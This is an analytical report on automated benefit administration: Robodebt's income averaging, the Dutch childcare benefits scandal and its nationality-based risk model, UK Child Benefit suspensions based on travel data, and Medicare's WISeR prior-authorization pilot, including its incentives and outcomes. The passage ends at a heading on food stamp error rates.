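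In California, refused claims were a bigger problem than the freeze. During the pandemic the department refused 3.4 million claims, about one in four, on the grounds that people had not answered requests for more information, usually identity documents. Many people had answered. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers got through to an employee. About 200,000 people appealed, and 78% of them won. Some of the other 3.2 million were fraudsters avoiding a hearing, but nobody knows how many were honest claimants.

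Lawmakers had ordered the department to report every week how many workers it found ineligible. By the end of June 2021 it had reported 705,000. It told Petek's office that it had taken "found ineligible" to mean only people who failed the eligibility rules, so it had left out everyone it refused over paperwork.

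## How did Robodebt work, and why was it a barrier?

Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued people the government had already paid, whereas Indiana and California withheld money from people who were still claiming it. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared old benefit records with tax records and demanded repayment from people whose figures did not match. The barrier was having to defend a claim, often years after spending the money.

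The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, gives the fullest account. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report.

### From a tax record to a debt

The process changed over the years, but it usually ran as follows.

1. The tax office gave the department the pay that employers had reported for each person. A computer compared it with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink.
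2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the person, by post or through a government online account, and told them to explain the difference on a website.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the computer divided the pay evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole tax year.
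4. For each fortnight on benefit, the system checked whether the averaged pay was high enough to reduce the benefit. If so, it recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the total. It could add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee.
5. The department then collected the money. It deducted repayments from people's current benefits, sent debt collectors after former recipients who did not respond, and took tax refunds.

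According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, people on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayments before deductions began. The department could also order banks to hand over people's savings, and its computers generated most of these orders automatically. Some people feared that the government would stop them from leaving the country.

The department had compared the same two sets of records for years, but had treated a difference between them only as a reason to look at someone's file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer. Officers averaged people's pay only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average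 matched what they had earned.

Under Robodebt, the department could treat the tax figure as correct without the employer or the recipient confirming it. The first comparison covered three tax years and produced 866,857 possible overpayments. At the old rate, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. In November 2016 the minister, Alan Tudge, announced that a new online system was starting 20,000 reviews a week, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. At that rate, the department could start reviews of every case in about 43 weeks.

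That would have been an enormous gain in capacity if the reviews had been accurate. Even then, the extra reviews would probably have recovered much less money per file than the old ones, because officers had already checked the files with the largest differences.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses her job. She receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares no earnings. Her employer reports paying her A$13,000 that year.

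| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights, in work | Last 13 fortnights, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What the average shows | A$500 | A$500 |
| What she declared to Centrelink | Nothing to declare | A$0 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$500 |

The average makes it look as though she hid A$6,500 of income while on benefits. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 a fortnight would reduce it by A$200, so over 13 fortnights the system would record an overpayment of A$2,600. The penalty would bring her bill to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

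The average also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't help her because she was not receiving a benefit then. People usually claim benefits when their earnings are lowest, so an average over the whole year tends to overstate their income during those fortnights.

The error disappears if the employer gives the exact dates of her job. Spread over the right 13 fortnights, A$13,000 comes to A$1,000 in each, and no income is assigned to the fortnights when she was on benefits. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the tax year. Even with the right dates, averaging could misstate the income of a casual worker whose hours varied between fortnights. Michigan's unemployment computer could make a similar mistake when it used quarterly wages.

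This mattered because Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned well in July and nothing in February was entitled to help in February.

The calculation needed only division, subtraction and a few rules, and the department did not train a model on past cases. A more sophisticated method would have had the same problem, because a yearly total does not show when someone earned the money.

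### How silence became a debt

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the letter as inviting people to rebut an inference. They usually needed old payslips to do so. The department asked about pay from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Some people were on bad terms with a former boss or did not want to reveal that they had been on welfare.

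The department also made it hard to ask for help. Staff who had studied "behavioural insights" left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. Nobody had tested the screens with users, and the site sometimes stopped working.

Many people probably never saw the letter. The department used the addresses in its records, but former recipients had often moved or stopped checking their online accounts. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme went the same way, 60% of reviews would lead to probably inaccurate debts. The share was higher in the early online version. By January 27, 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through that version.

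Replying could also lead to a debt. Some people logged on, saw the correct employer and yearly pay, and clicked to confirm them. The website did not warn them that the department would then average the pay, sometimes over a year in which they had worked only a few months. The system also sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, and it deleted some income that people had already declared. A whistleblower said that officers could not check the system's results against evidence people had already sent.

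People who received a debt notice still had no explanation of how the department had calculated the sum. A Senate committee report, extracted in barnoldlaw (2022), describes a woman with a brain injury whose repayments should have stopped while a tribunal reviewed her debt. Staff had noted this on her record but could not override the automated process.

Robodebt did not save the department much work. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. The reviews cost less than the old ones mainly when people did not respond, because the computer could then produce a debt without an officer asking the employer anything.

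### Who paid

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), gives the latest totals. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, around A$4,100 each on average. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, almost A$2,000 each on average.

The Royal Commission had earlier reported A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in debts written off. Adding these figures would probably count the refunded debts twice, since the court's total for all the unlawful debts is also close to A$1.75 billion.

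Irregular earnings are hard to declare correctly each fortnight, and some of the 433,000 had been overpaid. The court's settlement includes a category for people whose debts, recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had taken from them. Nobody knows how many people owed nothing, because the department had stopped doing the checks that would have shown this.

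Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reported that people took out loans, ran up credit cards and drew on their retirement savings to pay. Some first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The Royal Commission found that the scheme had contributed to the suicides of two young men and was confident there had been others. Beach says there are many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. The latest settlement therefore covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the debt materially contributed to the death.

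The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### The government's defence

When newspapers began reporting wrong debts at the end of 2016, ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who should not have had it, and insisted that the system had not changed. The department had matched tax and benefit records for years, but officers had previously investigated each difference before anyone received a debt.

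The more serious defence was that the department used averaging only as "a last resort", when someone had been given the chance to provide their real income but had not. Officials also called the average the best available evidence. An agency does need some way to deal with people who ignore its letters, or anyone could avoid repaying a real debt by not replying.

But averaging was hardly a last resort when it accounted for 76% of the online cases. The department could still get better evidence by requiring employers to provide pay records, but it had stopped doing so routinely because it took staff time.

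The defence failed in law because the department needed evidence that a debt existed, and a person's silence was not evidence of how much they had earned in any given fortnight. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. The department would have to show that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. The 10% penalty also required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, but the department had only assumed that they had.

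Two women took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department used other evidence to reduce the debt to zero, hoping to end the lawsuit before a judge could rule on averaging. It settled the second, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On November 19, 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

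Because the department settled, no court heard the "last resort" argument at a full trial, although tribunal members had already rejected averaging in individual cases. The argument was unlikely to succeed. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose if people sued to recover the money it had collected, and the government agreed to refund it. Parliament could have authorised averaging, but only by changing the rules for benefits people had received years earlier.

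### Two settlements and a form to fill in

The refunds did not end a class action that had begun in November 2019. The government settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to start. The court approved payments of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported an allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked to appeal against the first settlement.

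Under a new deal signed in September 2025, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. This includes A$475 million in compensation, with the rest covering legal costs and distributing the money. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the compensation the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Beach approved the deal on June 23, 2026.

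Claimants can choose a fixed sum or ask for an individual assessment. People can get A$1,750 without evidence if the government took more than they owed. Those who paid nothing, or no more than they owed, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. An individual assessment takes longer but can bring up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, as well as other damages.

About 125,000 people will share the compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That is at most a third of the 381,000 who lost money to the scheme, so the compensation has a take-up problem too. People had to register by May 15, 2026, and some of the others may have died, moved or decided that the sum was not worth the trouble. Any money left over goes back to the government. The government knew whom it had charged and how much it had taken, so it could have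 paid them at least the basic A$1,750 without asking them to apply, just as it had already refunded their debts.

Services Australia, which replaced the department, reports in *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026) that the lawyers running the settlement expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. They expect to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill to keep the payments from reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded part of the litigation is appealing over its share of the money, which the court set at A$35 million (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

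The unlawful debts and the two settlements total about A$2.4 billion, but most of that is debt the government had no right to collect. The settlements total about A$660 million, which excludes refunds and the cost of running the scheme.

### Britain stops Child Benefit on travel data

Britain repeated part of this pattern in 2025, when HMRC stopped Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants based on travel data and left them to prove that they still lived in Britain. The National Audit Office notes that the Home Office had told HMRC the data could only be a starting point for further enquiries. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family lost its benefit after a child had a seizure at the departure gate and they never boarded the plane.

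As in Australia, some of the questions were about events from years before. HMRC's pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the full rollout went back five years. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Some enquiries were about children born after the supposed absence.

HMRC took months to establish how often it had been wrong. It first told Parliament that it had confirmed 3,673 claimants as eligible by the end of October 2025. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reported that a minister then gave a figure of 14,994 for the end of November. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) says HMRC later found errors in how it had recorded the results. The corrected figures below come from Marks, HMRC's chief executive.

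| Month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

By July, HMRC had confirmed that about 61% of claimants in the closed cases were eligible. It made most of its findings of ineligibility in January and February, after most of the eligible parents had proved their case. In January, Marks said that the claimants in the 5,600 cases then open had not answered HMRC's letters or calls and that HMRC presumed they had left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Over the next month, the number found ineligible rose by 4,600. About half of all the ineligibility findings therefore seem to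 be based on claimants not replying.

Failing to reply is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Australia. A family that has emigrated probably won't answer a letter sent to its old address, whereas failing to reply to Centrelink had nothing to do with how much someone had earned. But a family that has moved within Britain may not answer either. Between February and July the number found ineligible fell by 300 as people challenged the decisions, and HMRC expects it to fall a little further.

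The British scheme did much less harm than Robodebt. HMRC changed its process within weeks of noticing the problems and paid eligible families what they had missed. A family with two children lost about £45 a week while its payments were stopped. By the end of December, HMRC had settled 93% of the cases in which it found the claimant eligible. HMRC also had legal discretion to suspend payments while it checked, although it used that discretion badly.

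Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records first and given people a month to respond before stopping any money. It now uses ferry and train records as well as flights. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. That share could still change a great deal, since in the first rollout it rose from 8% in December to 41% two months later. HMRC expects to save less than it had forecast and is considering searching further back in people's travel records to make up some of the difference.

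## How did the Dutch childcare benefits system come to treat eligible parents as fraudsters?

When the Dutch tax authority found a mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of a nursery bill, it demanded the whole benefit back and treated the parent as a fraudster. These mistakes were more often real than those in Robodebt, which charged people for income they had never earned.

### Paid first, settled later

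Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit towards the cost of registered childcare. The state covers a third of the bill for high earners and up to 96% for families on low incomes. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit in 2020. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, has paid it in advance and worked out the right amount afterwards since the scheme began in 2005. A parent who received too much must repay the difference.

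Politicians deliberately chose to pay parents first and check later, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). Toeslagen had to pay within eight weeks, before it could check much, and usually asked for money back long after parents had spent it. Paying early let parents pay the nursery on time, but it also helped a criminal group that brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Governments had been focusing more on fraud since 2011, and this case increased that focus.

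Paying benefits in advance does not have to ruin anyone financially. Suppose two families each have a childcare bill of €12,000 for the year, and each leaves €80 of its own share unpaid.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit paid in advance | €11,520 | €3,996 |
| Family's own share | €480 | €8,004 |
| Debt if the state covers its percentage of what was paid | €77 | €27 |
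| Debt if the family loses the whole benefit | €11,520 | €3,996 |

Toeslagen applied the rule in the last row of the table. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete contribution, was enough for Toeslagen to reclaim all the benefit it had paid and stop future payments. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Under this reading, the poorer family in the example owes 150 times what it would owe under a proportionate rule, and almost three times as much as the richer family owes for the same lapse. If the lapse lasted three years, the poorer family would owe €34,560.

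### From a flag to a debt

Toeslagen's software calculated each award and produced a draft decision. Once a month it turned the drafts into formal decisions in bulk and scheduled the payments. Before each monthly run, a risk model introduced in 2013 scored the applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores by hand. An official might review only the data, or ask the parent for documents. Toeslagen could withhold the new payment until the official was satisfied, and would then pay any arrears.

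Up to this point, the system matches the arrangement that did best in the earlier comparison of two tools, with software paying the clear claims and staff looking at the doubtful ones. The trouble began once a file reached an official, who could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. Officials asked for more evidence of entitlement, but when parents asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong, Toeslagen often gave no answer, so they had to disprove an accusation without knowing what it was.

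Parents who owed money could normally ask to repay in instalments, but Toeslagen refused this to anyone it considered guilty of "intent or gross negligence" and demanded the full amount at once. For parents already labelled as fraudsters, it assumed such guilt by default if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, without checking what they had intended. As Amnesty International points out, a family with several children in care for 32 hours a week could easily receive €10,000.

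Toeslagen used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of instalment requests faster. The size of a debt is poor evidence of intent, and it was even worse here because the all-or-nothing rule made debts large. Even the high-income family in the example would exceed the threshold because of €80.

Families fell behind on rent and mortgages, and some lost their homes. Others lost jobs or marriages. Toeslagen was under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud work.

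### What the model looked at

The staff who built the model trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says in one description that staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores, and in another that they in principle checked everything above 0.8, topped up with the highest scores below that. The staff doing the checks could not see which indicators had produced a score.

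One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Toeslagen's director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high one by itself. On the May 2018 scoring card, the two possible answers differed by nine points. The regulator could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013.

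Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully and EU citizens must be registered with a Dutch municipality. But the model took neither condition into account, so it scored an eligible foreign parent as riskier than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory, and Amnesty International calls it racial profiling.

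The nationality indicator disappeared from the model when Toeslagen retrained it in 2018, because nationality no longer helped to predict errors. The tax authority put this down to better public information and a better application form, which had reduced mistakes. If that is right, the indicator had probably been flagging people who struggled with the form, and most of them were not trying to cheat.

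The director said the model was meant to catch errors before the money went out, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year. An official could have served that purpose by phoning a parent about a missing signature.

### Whole agencies under suspicion

Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, CAF, to find people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. CAF mostly investigated childcare organisations, including agencies that place children with childminders. Some parents who used these organisations lost their benefits as a group. The best-known case involved 232 families who used one childminding agency. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, concluded in 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh with them.

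Toeslagen used nationality differently in these investigations. From July 2013, it ran a monthly query to count applications by nationality. After a tip-off, staff might include nationality in a quick scan of the people involved. In two cases they requested the details of every applicant with a particular nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality discriminatory too.

Its third finding concerned old records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which Toeslagen had no need to keep. These records have caused much confusion. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that Toeslagen still held them for 1.4 million people in 2018 and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. The records did not affect the risk model, which counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, but staff did look up second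 nationalities in some CAF cases.

| | Risk model | Recovery rules | CAF investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it affected | Individual applicants with high scores | Any parent in whose file Toeslagen found an error | Customers of a suspected agency |
| What it did | Sent the file to an official and could delay payment | Turned an error into a debt for the whole benefit | Put many families under suspicion together |
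| Role of nationality | Dutch or not, until October 2018 | None in the rule itself | Staff searched by specific nationality |

### A cabinet resigns

The scandal became widely known in 2018. A parliamentary committee began investigating in July 2020 and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that December. On January 15, 2021, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte stayed on as caretaker and later led the next government.

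In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In February 2024 a broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy and public services published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), which held ministers, parliament and the courts responsible and warned that the same thing could happen again.

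### How much of the damage did the algorithm do?

Amnesty International's report on the affair calls the tax authorities' profiling model a "small but important" part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), written for Dutch readers, makes the same qualification. Amnesty's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), is less cautious and says that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents as a result of profiling built into the system. Outside the Netherlands, people often remember the affair as a case of a racist algorithm.

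The case for treating the algorithm as central is that it chose which families to check. An unchecked family could make the same small mistake and keep its money. The selection was also unfair to foreigners, which was wrong even when no debt followed, and neither parents nor officials could see how it worked. Amnesty International adds that payments stopped as soon as the algorithm selected someone, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says only that selection could delay payment.

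But the model probably did not select enough people to explain the number of victims. If it sent staff 100 applications a month from the start of 2013 until April 2019, the date of the last scoring card the regulator obtained, it sent about 7,600 in total. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Even if every selected application had belonged to a different victim, the model would account for about 17% of them. The true share could be higher if many more than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8. A count of how many recognised parents the model had flagged would be much better evidence.

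The timing is also evidence against the model being the cause, since the crackdown on fraud started two years before it. The model did not use second nationalities, so it can't easily explain harm to Dutch citizens with an immigrant background, unless another indicator stood in for origin. CAF's searches could explain that harm instead. So could low income, because the poorest families received the largest benefits and therefore had the most to repay.

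If Toeslagen had kept the model but reduced benefits in proportion to the error, the low-income parent in the example would have had a tiresome check and a bill for €77. If it had instead picked files at random under the same recovery rules, fewer of the families would have been foreign, but those caught with a small mistake would still have lost their entire benefit. The model also found more mistakes than a random draw would have, so under the all-or-nothing rule it ruined more people.

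Harsh rules and the way officials applied them therefore seem to have caused most of the financial harm. The model mainly made that harm less random and more discriminatory. Banning self-learning algorithms from such decisions, as Amnesty International recommends, would have removed one source of discrimination but not the €11,520 debt.

### Who counts as a victim

The government promised victims at least €30,000 each. Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge, reported to parliament in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* that 69,577 people had applied by the end of 2025. The 43,753 recognised as victims had received an average of about €40,400. Compensation includes 25% of the amount a parent wrongly lost, plus €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. For a parent who lost €11,520 and waited nine years, those two items come to €11,880. Even if she also got her €11,520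 back, the total would be €23,400, so she would receive the €30,000 minimum, as about 60% of recognised parents did.

Assessing the applicants took almost five years. By April 2021, 31,325 people had applied and officials had finished 1,607 full assessments. They had done about half by the end of 2023, when applications closed, and nearly all by the end of 2025.

The quick first check that preceded the full assessment was often wrong. It missed about 14,740 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, a third of all recognised victims. Judging from Palmen's totals, the full assessment reversed more than 40% of the first check's refusals when applicants persisted. Another 5,286 people gave up after the first check turned them down. Some of them were probably victims too, but confirming this would require reviewing their files.

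The scheme may have erred even more often in the other direction, by compensating people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that there were at least 20,000 such people, based on seven closely involved sources and internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, they would have received at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry will not ask for the money back.

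The insiders' estimate is weaker evidence than a new review of a random sample would be. If the estimate is right, fewer than 24,000 of the people recognised as victims were real victims, and the risk model could account for up to about a third of them instead of 17%. The algorithm would then be a bigger cause than it appears from the official figures, but still not the main one.

### Still waiting in 2026

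By the end of 2025 the redress operation had cost about €6.9 billion, including about €1.7 billion in basic compensation, according to the government's written answers to parliament, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The rest paid for costs including debt relief, municipal support and staff, who numbered more than 2,300 at the start of 2025. Courts had ordered the redress agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times.

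The agency had also received 19,903 objections, of which 8,703 were still open. Of those it formally decided, 37% succeeded at least in part. It closed nearly half without a formal decision, often through a settlement.

Parents whose losses went beyond the standard amounts can claim more, and about 19,000 had done so by March 2026. They can enter their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, or tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out the damage. Four out of five choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), although the website can produce an offer within a month and SGH takes three times as long. Parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on a claim, Moinat told parliament in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), citing the newspaper Trouw. Parents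 who were once ruined over a government form may still have good reason to prefer talking to a person.

SGH closes about 300 cases a month. The government wants every parent entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027, which Palmen says requires closing at least 675 a month. At the September 2026 pace, roughly 5,600 parents would still have no offer by then. Palmen has appointed a task force to speed up the process and warned that faster procedures may require more from parents and their lawyers. In October the government also proposed clearer steps and deadlines for help from municipalities (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

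Children's claims are less settled. The government had promised to review the files of children taken into care, but in September it emerged that it would not do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). The programme spoke to a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. On November 25, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to one affected parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling on December 3 (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If it stands, many more children may be able to claim damages of their own.

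## What pushes an agency towards refusing claims?

The Dutch tax authority was under pressure to recover enough money to fund its own fraud work, so it benefited from a family's repayment even when the family had done little wrong. Other agencies work under budgets, contracts and targets that make refusing an entitled person cheaper than paying. These rules can determine whether the same software adds capacity or rebuilds a barrier.

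### Budgets that assume people won't claim

Suppose a million people qualify for a benefit worth £2,000 a year, and 60% of them usually claim it. The department that runs it bases its forecasts on past take-up, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does, and budgets £1.2 billion. It then buys software that explains the rules clearly and checks claims in minutes, and take-up rises to 75%. The software saves £20 of staff time on each of the 750,000 claims, or £15 million in all. But the benefit now costs £1.5 billion, so the savings cover only a twentieth of the £300 million shortfall.

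The 150,000 new claimants were already entitled to claim, and the tool did what the department bought it to do. Yet the program is recorded as a quarter over budget. Its spending would have matched the forecast if the tool had left those people too confused to claim.

Schmitz and colleagues describe this as a lack of "slack", meaning how far demand can move before a government has to change its budgets or rules. Slack is low where a budget assumes many eligible people won't claim, and where each successful claim is expensive. They also cite research showing that some governments knowingly tolerate burdens that reduce take-up, or even keep them on purpose.

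Spending forecasts put indirect pressure on decisions about individual claims. A British official gains nothing by refusing a claim, and the department owes the money even if spending exceeds the forecast. The forecast matters earlier, when ministers choose between a tool that finds eligible people and one that finds overpayments. A government could weaken this pressure by publishing the cost of full take-up next to the forecast, so that a rise in claims would be treated as a known possibility instead of an overspend.

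### A contractor that earns money from refusals

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, has traditionally let doctors treat patients first and bill afterwards. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year test of advance approval called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The test applies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal.

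CMS assigned each state to a technology company and encouraged the companies to use AI. A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance, or treat the patient and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays. If the company refuses a request and the doctor goes ahead anyway, Medicare will pay only if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. Medicare's coverage rules have not changed.

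CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out how the companies earn their money.

1. CMS works out what Medicare usually pays for the treatment in that area.
2. It subtracts a percentage for the claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already refusing in 2025.
3. It pays the company 25% of the rest for each request the company refuses.
4. It cuts that payment by 5% or 10% if the company scores poorly on quality.

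Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 and the ordinary contractors used to refuse 5% of claims for it. The company earns $237.50 for refusing a request, or $213.75 with the worst quality score, but nothing for approving one. Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

The program has several safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal. A company loses its payment if the doctor gets the request approved by resubmitting it within 120 days or by winning an appeal at any time. Refusing the same request again normally brings no further payment. CMS can also reduce a company's payments or remove it from the program. According to DLA Piper (2026), the agency's view is that companies have no incentive to refuse requests, only to decide correctly the first time.

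This argument has some merit, because a resubmitted request takes up the company's time and brings in no extra money. But it gives the company a reason to avoid refusals that doctors will contest, which are not always the wrongful ones. A busy practice may drop a sound request because nobody has time to argue, and the company then keeps its $237.50. If the practice contests the refusal and wins, the company loses that money, as it would have by approving the request at the start, and also pays for the extra reviews.

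The quality penalty is also small. A company that falls from the best score to the worst loses 10% of its pay, which it can make up by refusing about 11% more requests.

Doctors can earn an exemption from review if they submit at least ten requests and the company approves at least 90% of them. This should spare reliable doctors a lot of paperwork, but the company that decides the requests also works out who qualifies, and it can't earn anything from a doctor it has exempted. For a doctor with ten requests, two refusals prevent the exemption unless the company has chosen a lower threshold.

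### WISeR's first months

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports a study of health records from the pilot's first six months. Patients in the six pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than trends elsewhere would predict, and received the other targeted services nearly 20% less often.

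The prior authorization program probably caused most of the fall in use. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports no significant change in the use of some other services that CMS had planned to include but never did. The records also include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

The study can't show whether patients needed the treatments they didn't get. The effect was smaller in the second three months, perhaps because patients were catching up on delayed treatment or because doctors had learned to write requests that pass. In the second case, the program would have added paperwork without greatly changing who gets treated, a possibility the researchers raise.

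Some of the early fall probably came from delay. The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS for records about the program and published about 1,000 pages of them. They show that one approval request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to reply within three days. Hanson reports that in April a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state found that approval alone took four to eight weeks. Patients had previously had the whole procedure within about two weeks.

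In the first three months, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing letters or patterns of refusals. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no decision letters. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in those three months, and Washington's contractor, Virtix, refused more than it approved. By contrast, Ohio's contractor warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was. The payment formula is therefore not the only influence on these decisions.

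PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that CMS officials expect approval rates to improve as doctors become familiar with the required documents. If they are right, some early refusals happened because a document was missing, not because the patient didn't need the treatment. Under the formula, a company earns as much from refusing a claim over a missing document, if nobody contests it, as from stopping a useless operation.

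The figures needed to settle this are not public. In June 2026, lawmakers asked CMS for each state's numbers of approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeals, according to a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026). The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal of the program. In a 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances in later years.

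### How the food stamp error rate is built

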